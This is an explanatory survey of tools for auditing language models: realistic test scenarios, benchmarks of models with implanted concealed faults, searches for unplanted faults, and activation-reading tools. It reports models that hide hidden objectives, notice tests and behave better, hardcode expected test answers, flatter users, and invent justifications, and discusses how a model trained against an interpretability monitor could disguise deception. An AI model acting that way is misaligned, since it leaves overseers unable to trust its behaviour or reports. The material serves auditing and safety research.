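A target that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and people revised the seeds to make the scenarios more believable. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. But several targets also took fewer unrequested actions, probably because opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane details, and some models missed them. A better score on a more realistic test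 may therefore simply mean that the target didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave.

Coding audits were especially easy to tell from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The "realism win rate", their measure of how well the audits pass for real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the artificial setting may not have been hiding much of it.

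Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri's third version has an add-on that tests a model inside the software that surrounds it in real use. It also incorporates Bloom, a tool for measuring one chosen behaviour in depth. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that the tool's scores correlate strongly with human labels and reliably separate ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral. Meridian's current version, *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds.

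### Docent reads what has already happened

A single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a person can read only a few transcripts. Docent can diagnose failures, as it did on Terminal-Bench. Transluce says it can also measure how common a behaviour is by having a judge model apply the user's rubric, and that some users run it on transcripts from reinforcement learning to catch unwanted behaviour while a model is still in training.

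Docent found that GPT-4o was trying to use software packages missing from the test environment of InterCode, a benchmark for assessing the risk of AI cyberattacks. When Transluce added the packages, the model's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%, so the original test had underestimated what the model could do. Anyone could easily confirm this by installing the packages and running the test again.

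### A test with known faults

A list of the faults a tool found doesn't show how many it missed. To measure that, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. The faults came from a set of 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

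Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers implanted it in two ways and trained the models to conceal it in two ways. The first implanting method used demonstrations, mixing 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations of a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had the behaviour. The researchers then told the target that it was PRISM-4.

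Many of the models confessed when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers used an automated red team to draw out confessions and had a language model rewrite the answers without the confessions. Half of the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half also learned to avoid the original confessions, which made them confess less often.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and was told to find the implanted behaviour. It could chat normally with the target in all 13 settings and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After producing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any matched the implanted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target in each setting, or 896 times per setting.

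| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Three tools that generate varied prompts automatically | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (altering activations to make the target more honest) | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write 20 or 100 different prompts at a time. They run the target on all of them and give the agent the responses. Without this automation, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. The improvement therefore came from the extra search, which required no more human labour.

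The success test was lenient. An agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas a developer with ten suspicions would have to find out which one was right. Every target also had an implanted fault, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would report a fault in a model without one. The researchers used 12 of the 56 models to tune the tools, which may have improved the results on those models.

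### Results depend on how the target was trained

The best tool's overall success rate of 58.0% averages two groups of models with very different results. On models trained on documents, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs if the models had only imitated the rewritten answers, and in 82.6% if they had also learned to avoid confessing. The overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. Much of the tool's success probably comes from prompting the target in a form close to the documents that half of the models learned from.

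Averaged over all the tools, agents found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which learned from documents and only imitated the rewritten answers. They found 22.2% in the hardest group, which learned from demonstrations and also learned to avoid confessing. In that group, agents did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with ordinary chat, and the best tool raised the success rate by only 2.1 percentage points. A company that tested its tools only on the easiest group would trust them far too much.

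Five of the tools read or altered the target's activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but lowered it by three to four points in models that had learned to avoid confessing. One that describes activations in words and another that alters them to encourage confessions each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. None of the five did nearly as well overall as the best prompting tools.

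The benefit for a single behaviour could be much larger. In the easiest group, the agent found scepticism about proposed AI regulation in one run out of 16 when it used ordinary chat. It found the behaviour in eight runs with a tool that lists concepts active inside the network, because concepts such as AI governance gave it something to ask about, and in 14 with the tool that describes activations in words. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two automatic prompting tools, which don't use the model's internals, and the researchers had used this behaviour, among others, to tune the tools.

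### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, and found that some tools that did well alone did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. It arises partly because the agent had to recognise clues without being told the true behaviour. In one test of the tools alone, a judge model was given that behaviour and decided whether the tool's output pointed towards it.

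In two thirds of the runs that offered the text-completion technique, the agent never used it. The automatic version reliably exposed certain behaviours in models trained on documents, but agents that had to write the prompts themselves found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. They also tended to write prompts that produced what the target would have said anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent with misleading evidence. Honesty steering often made targets admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself. Agents without the summaries almost never raised these ideas.

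Petri still helped agents find some faults. In 41 of 64 runs, agents using its summaries identified the habit of deferring to users who were wrong, compared with 17 runs using ordinary chat. But they identified excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using ordinary chat. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so its low overall score partly reflects their poor match with the 14 behaviours.

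Sometimes the agent had good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A tool revealed internal concepts related to the input and output of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. Petri's summaries described another model growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which the agent mistook for sycophancy.

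A stronger investigator might make fewer of these mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that how a tool is presented may matter less as agents become more capable. But all their experiments use Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, and there seems to be no published rerun with a stronger one. Neglect looks like the easiest problem to fix, since automating the prompts helped a lot. False confessions are harder to fix, because even a very capable agent needs an independent way to tell them from true ones. In a real audit, the target would probably also be stronger than Llama 3.3, so a better investigator might not have an advantage.

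### Do implanted faults resemble real ones?

Each AuditBench model learned one particular fault from thousands of training examples. This narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the network, so the faults may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually from ordinary training. But the models also learned to hide their faults, which makes them harder to catch than models that misbehave openly. Nobody knows which combination of training methods produces models that best resemble a future model that conceals its aims, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

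The benchmark also had an accidental fault. A language model scanned 11,060 of the agents' transcripts for behaviour that nobody had implanted, and found that some targets continued past the end of their answers and made up the user's reply. A follow-up check found this in 20.3% of the transcripts. The researchers traced it to a mistake in the training data, where 11.2% of the examples had the model write the user's turn. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few that remained were false alarms. This is good evidence that language models can find a fault nobody was looking for, at least when it is frequent and visible in the text.

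Different methods work best for different implanted faults. Anthropic released another version of Llama 3.3 70B whose hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Simple prompting methods failed to reveal this objective, but an internal concept related to reinforcement learning gave a clue. So AuditBench's finding that prompting works best may not hold for a model that pursues a broader goal.

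*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) searched six openly available models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, for faults that nobody had implanted. It catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in over 175,000 transcripts. One search method used access to the model's internals to gradually change prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generated and tested large numbers of prompts. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a lifeboat dilemma, and one of the Qwen models encouraged a seriously ill user to commit suicide to save the family money.

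The search also revealed gaps in the rubrics. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People reviewed transcripts from the search, and an agent revised the rubric until the judge's verdicts consistently matched theirs. Once a rubric is sound, a larger search needs little extra labour, but each new behaviour needs another round of human review.

Chowdhury and colleagues also sampled many responses to the prompts their search had found. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in almost all of them, but these rates apply only to those prompts. Comparing rates between models is also risky. Anthropic warns of this for its own deliberate searches, in which the scenarios often contained details tailored to the models under test. A higher rate in one model may only mean that the search found a version of the scenario that worked better on that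 model.

Searching for whole categories of ordinary questions instead of individual prompts can make such findings more relevant. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for categories broad enough to turn up in real use but specific enough to make a model reliably violate its developer's description of how it should behave.

Developers can also look for faults in real conversations. OpenAI used AI judges to check millions of conversations for misbehaviour, and found that those in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. Users seemed unable to notice some of the problems the judges reported. In those cases the user's reaction can't be used to check the judge, so a person would have to examine the conversation.

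## Can AI explain what happens inside another model?

AI tools can now describe a network's activations in fluent English, and some of these descriptions have helped researchers find real faults. But the descriptions also contain many false statements, and in a large test in August 2026 they did not help agents predict how a model would behave.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected individual neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Doing this by hand is impractical for a network with millions of neurons, so researchers later gave the task to language models.

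### Describing one neuron at a time

A language model can describe a neuron automatically by reading the passages in which the neuron is most active and writing a short description of what they share. A second model, the simulator, reads only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of new passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly, and around 0 if the description is useless. No person has to judge the description, so the method needs only compute. Choi and colleagues at Transluce used this score in 2024 to test an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed GPT-4 at describing neurons.

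A high score shows that the description captures when the neuron fires, but safety researchers usually want to know what the rest of the network does with the signal, which the score doesn't measure. Many neurons also seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore built sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, and had language models describe the features instead.

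Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this detour was mostly unnecessary. He re-examined InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had looked hopelessly mixed, and attributed this to flaws in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, neuron descriptions are worth revisiting, but researchers would still have to explain how thousands of well-described neurons combine to produce one bad answer.

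### A short list of concepts

Newer tools train a model to interpret whole activations. In Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders, an encoder compares the activation at each token with 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and keeps only the 16 that match most strongly. A decoder, a lightly retrained copy of the target model, receives those concepts and a question in English, but not the activations themselves. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick concepts useful for many questions.

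Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained the pair on web text, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. They cut each passage into three stretches of 16 tokens. The target processes the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle one, and the decoder has to predict the last. If *c* stands for the concepts and *s*₁ to *s*₁₆ for the tokens of the last stretch, training minimises

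−[log P(*s*₁ | *c*) + log P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *c*) + … + log P(*s*₁₆ | *s*₁, …, *s*₁₅, *c*)]

This step can use any text, so nobody has to label the data. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married.

The decoder's predictions improved steadily as training grew from 18 million tokens, but the score for how well people could interpret its concepts began to level off at about 100 million. By 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts had stopped appearing, so the researchers added a term to the training objective that revived them. Sparse autoencoders with 50 active features eventually overtook the new encoder on the interpretability score.

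Huang and colleagues then tested the decoder on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. When the jailbreak disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action in 50% of cases. Every other method stayed below 30%, including asking the target model what it had just done. With another jailbreak, the decoder did more than three times as well when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit and gave it the full activations. The short list of concepts lets people inspect the tool, but here it also left out information the decoder needed.

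In another experiment, the target had to name a large prime number, such as the 9,973rd, and the prompt contained the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". The target tended to make up a clever calculation when asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut. The decoder often revealed the hint, but with the 16-concept limit it did so only after the longest training runs.

The list of concepts is meant to let a person check the decoder's more surprising answers. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but in about half of cases the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts, but the same description also mentioned full stops and references to future events, so this is weak support. There is better support in an arithmetic example. Llama often gives 9.11 as greater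 than 9.9, and the decoder's answers sometimes described the model as considering times and dates. Date-related concepts were active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake, which is evidence about its cause as well as about what the activations contain.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations and is not limited to a short list of concepts. Researchers insert the whole activation into the oracle's input, in place of a word, and add a question, such as whether the target model has detected that someone is testing it. Training raises the probability the oracle assigns to the correct answer, so researchers need activations for which they know that answer. One way to get them is to give the target an instruction, such as to construct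 a paradox about quantum mechanics, and then ask the oracle about activations from that conversation.

Examples of this kind cover a narrow range of questions, so researchers often pretrain the oracle on a task with almost unlimited data. The oracle receives an activation and reproduces up to 50 tokens of the preceding text. This generally makes it better at answering questions later. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 on between 16,000 and 3 million such sequences, but after two or three million, the oracles ignored the questions in one test and recited the earlier text instead.

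Rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one offered an irrelevant theory about how memorable a brand name was. These problems arise partly because questions contain clues. If a researcher asks whether the target has inferred that the user is Russian, an oracle can give a believable answer without using the activation.

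### From activations to text and back

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, need neither questions nor known answers. Anthropic published the method in May 2026. One copy of the target model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original numbers. If *h* is the activation, *z* the text and R(*z*) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

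‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect.

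An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never had an activation as input. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these guesses, which brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount.

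For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text, and agent transcripts are often much longer.

The explanations became more informative as the reconstructions improved. On five tests with known answers, NLAs for three Claude models scored higher as they were trained, though sometimes only slightly. In one classification test, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

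The best-known success came from an audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found some that did.

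Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the explanation of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions, and shifted the model's real activations in the direction from the rabbit version to the mouse version. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house". So the explanation had captured, though imperfectly, something that affects the output.

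Companies worry that a model may recognise a safety test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The figure was under 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude. These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of 50 sampled explanations referred to an evaluation, so sampling more tokens would have given higher percentages. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant sentences.

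The researchers also gave NLAs to an agent auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model exploited the supposed biases of reward models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and hid that it was doing so. It had learned about the biases from invented documents about an Oxford study. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the odd habits all came from the model's knowledge of these biases. Without access to the training data, it succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The NLA did not help it find significantly more of the individual habits. The choice of layer also mattered, because explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer's activations mentioned particular biases but never the idea that connected them.

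### Why a good score does not make an explanation true

The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser and the reconstructor could develop a private code, and in early experiments without the initial training on Claude's guesses, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers expect that enough further training would eventually produce a code.

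Readable explanations can still be false. In the rhyme example, the NLA's explanation included the false claim that the prompt contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". False claims about the input are common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

The objective helps explain why. Suppose a passage is about the records of a Korean dynasty, and the explanation wrongly says that it names one of the dynasty's kings. The wrong name is still related to Korea, history and royalty, so it helps the reconstructor recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject harmed it more than deleting irrelevant ones. On single transcripts, the differences were too noisy to reliably separate true claims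 from false ones. Claims were more often true when they were about broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens, so the researchers give those claims more weight.

These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the input with the input, which isn't possible for a claim about what the model was planning. The verbaliser is a capable language model and may add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. It also started out imitating Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, so it may be biased towards explanations that Claude would tend to give. A theme that recurs across many explanations could therefore reflect either the target's activations or a bias of the verbaliser.

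Prediction has the same weakness. A Predictive Concept Decoder is scored on how well it predicts the next words, and it can often predict them from the subject of the text, regardless of what the target model is computing.

Sparse autoencoders and several other older interpretability methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study with a similar result, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific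 alternatives. These controls matter even more when the tool writes fluent English, because fluent English is easy to believe.

A developer could also make a good tool unreliable by training the target model against the tool's reports, since the target may learn to represent a concept in a way the tool misses instead of ceasing to represent it. With an NLA, the target could come to represent deception in a way that the verbaliser describes as something harmless. The NLAs leave between 20% and 40% of the variance unexplained, so such a change might barely affect the reconstruction score, and the developer would see no sign of deception in the explanations.

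Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly even when its target would lie, because the verbaliser is rewarded for describing the target's activation fully. That argument fails once the target has something to gain from a misleading description. There seems to be no published experiment that trains a model against an NLA, so nobody knows how much training it would take to make the descriptions misleading.

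### Does an explanation help to predict behaviour?

A correct explanation should help someone predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test three tools that researchers had used successfully in earlier audits: activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders.

The researchers first collected odd behaviour, mostly from real conversations. For each prompt, they drew 30 responses from the target model, and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged anything unexpected. An agent then edited the prompt in ten to fifteen ways, drew 30 new responses each time and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and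 "b", only one response in 30 was wrong, so the original names had caused the mistake.

The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only true claims with a measured change of at least 50 points and false ones with a change of at most 15, to leave a clear margin. The false claims were about edits that the agent had thought promising enough to try. After removing vague, unreproducible and confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3 8B. The answers came from counting responses, not from anyone's opinion of an explanation, and each investigation cost one or two dollars.

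A predictor agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The scores below are for claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
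| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini much worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen either. Karvonen and colleagues tried between two and ten uses of each tool, and had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings, but neither made a difference.

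The tools did influence the predictors. NLA explanations changed Opus's verdict on more than a tenth of the claims, mostly towards "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user had named no channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of another tool. The NLA explanation was about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the default was irrelevant. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else.

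The explanations usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but not that one caused the other. NLA explanations stated the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims that the researchers examined. Weaker clues were more common, but they added almost nothing to the information the predictor already had from the conversation.

These results seem to conflict with the successful audits, including the one of Haiku 3.5. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the faults came from. A model trained to have a strange hidden habit often has an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as biased reward models in a conversation about recipes, and an agent can look for the concept that doesn't belong. Ordinary mistakes come from something in the prompt, so nothing stands out. Even with implanted faults, the AuditBench tools that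 used activations helped mainly on the easiest models. There is still no clear evidence that activation oracles help an agent explain the faults of a normally trained model.

The test is limited to behaviour that an edit to the prompt can switch on or off, and anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its effect. Interpretability is most valuable where no such experiment exists, such as in detecting a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers also excluded tools that alter activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment. Still, if a tool fails on questions with known answers, there is little reason to trust it when its answers can't be checked.

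Supporters of NLAs say they are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues doubt this too. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, including the Russian answers, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the models named that cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in all attempts. Opus 4.1 did so in every attempt for the Russian answers. A tool that could identify which of several good guesses is right would therefore be more useful than one that adds another.

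The experiments were more useful as training data. When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, it became almost as good as Opus 4.8 at predicting the effect of new edits. It also got better at a different test, in which it had to say whether it had changed its answer to suit the user's stated opinion. Before training, it always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where it had changed its answer and 9% of the cases where it hadn't.

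This did not require the model to look inside itself, since a different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. It also did not make the model good at explaining itself in its own words. Models trained to write explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that were often wrong.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

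*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on safety problems. Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. For years its main aim had been to break networks into understandable parts and explain how those parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within six to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding its cause.

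A complete explanation of what happens inside a model has proved difficult. The problem is also urgent, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its output and written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey thinks translating activations into text is tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

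## What can AI researchers achieve when success can be scored?

AI agents can outperform experienced researchers on some research problems when every attempt can be scored and costs little to run. The best evidence comes from two studies that Anthropic published in April and August 2026, in which teams of Claude agents researched alignment problems. The agents raised their scores substantially, mainly by trying far more ideas than a person could. Many of their methods also worked on related tasks, but the one method from the April study that Anthropic tried on a production model made no significant difference.

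### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

If AI systems become better than people at a task, people will still have to train them without being able to judge their work reliably. The April study used a small-scale version of this problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model stands in for the human and labels training examples, getting some of them wrong. A stronger model then learns from those labels. The research problem is to find a training method that makes the stronger model better than the weak one, and ideally as good as if every label had been correct.

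Wen and colleagues scored each method by its performance gap recovered:

(trained score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

The trained score is the student's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher, and the ceiling is its accuracy after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60, the student's trained score is 75, and the ceiling is 80. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the method scores 0.75. A method that leaves the student no better than the teacher scores 0, and one that leaves it worse than the teacher scores below 0.

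In this example, one point of accuracy changes the score by 0.05. If the ceiling were only 64, one point would change it by 0.25, and a method could easily look best by chance. The researchers therefore chose two models far apart, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

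Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One method trained the student only on labels the teacher was confident about. Their best result was 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, common tools for training models, and the researchers' code for the earlier methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and copied each other's code. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned only a score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method scored 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

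The agents had some advantages over the two researchers. They had roughly seven times as long, since the researchers would have worked about 112 hours between them at eight hours a day. They also started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods, whereas the researchers were tuning old ones. An agent may therefore have achieved no more per hour than a researcher, although agent hours were much easier to buy.

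### What the agents came up with

Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. One method, which scored 0.78, tries to identify the teacher's errors. Before any training, it has the strong model choose between replies, using several differently worded prompts and showing the replies in both orders. It then estimates how the teacher's error rate depends on factors such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model made the same choice. It combines the two models' choices into a corrected label for each example. The student trains on these labels, and the method then uses the trained student's predictions to correct them again.

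Another method, which scored 0.75, keeps only half of the training examples, favouring those whose labels match the labels of similar examples. Similarity is measured using the strong model's activations. A simpler method, which scored 0.68, trains first on the labels the teacher was most confident about and then on all of them at half the learning rate.

A more elaborate method reached 0.93. Without using labels, it looks for a pattern in the student's activations that separates better replies from worse ones, and it gives more weight to examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher. After a round of ordinary training, it makes small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make the student's verdicts more confident, and more consistent when the two replies swap places. It runs this whole process 16 times and combines the results.

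People could still follow these methods, and the researchers spent far less time checking them than inventing them would have taken. The methods became more complex early in the run, but later the scores kept rising while complexity stayed about the same. The agents also tested which components mattered, so they had probably removed many that did not.

### Varied starting points helped, fixed workflows hurt

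Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. One was to use interpretability tools, and another was to change how much weight each training example gets. Wen and colleagues compared this team with nine agents that had no suggestions. The second team settled on a few similar ideas, such as having the student train on its own predictions, and made slower progress. It still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

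To measure the variety of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort them into 11 families and calculated the entropy at each step:

−(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₁ log₂ *p*₁₁)

Here *p*₁ is the share of agents working on the first family of ideas, and so on, and empty families add zero. Nine agents working on nine different families would have an entropy of about 3.2 bits. If they all worked on the same family, the entropy would be 0. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without suggestions but not in the other team.

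More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. The researchers tried a fixed workflow in which an agent proposed an idea, wrote a plan, coded it, ran a quick check, trained the model in full and analysed the results. This workflow led agents to run a large experiment even when the idea depended on an untested assumption. Agents without a workflow tended to test the assumption first with a small experiment, and went on to full training only if it held.

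Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also worked much worse. Most of the ideas fell into a few kinds, and many that sounded principled didn't work. An agent free to change course could have dropped those after the first bad results. Unlike a workflow or a list of finished ideas, a vague suggestion affects where an agent starts but leaves it free to respond to what it finds.

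The researchers also tried evolutionary search, a standard procedure that keeps and modifies ideas based on their scores, without using information about why an idea failed. If a promising method fails because its learning rate is too high, evolutionary search may eliminate that whole line of research, whereas an agent can read the training log, lower the rate and try again. The findings about workflows, lists of ideas and evolutionary search are less certain than the main result because they come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

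### Do the methods work elsewhere?

The agents could submit unlimited predictions, so they could optimise against the test even though they never saw its answers. For a fairer test, the researchers took two methods that the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to tasks that had played no part in the search. They used one task on mathematics and another on code, in which the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves.

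| Method | Mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best on the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method kept nearly all its advantage on mathematics and about half of it on code, where it was still twice as good as the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on the predictions the strong model made before training. Those predictions were much less accurate for code than for mathematics, and on code the method made the student worse than its teacher.

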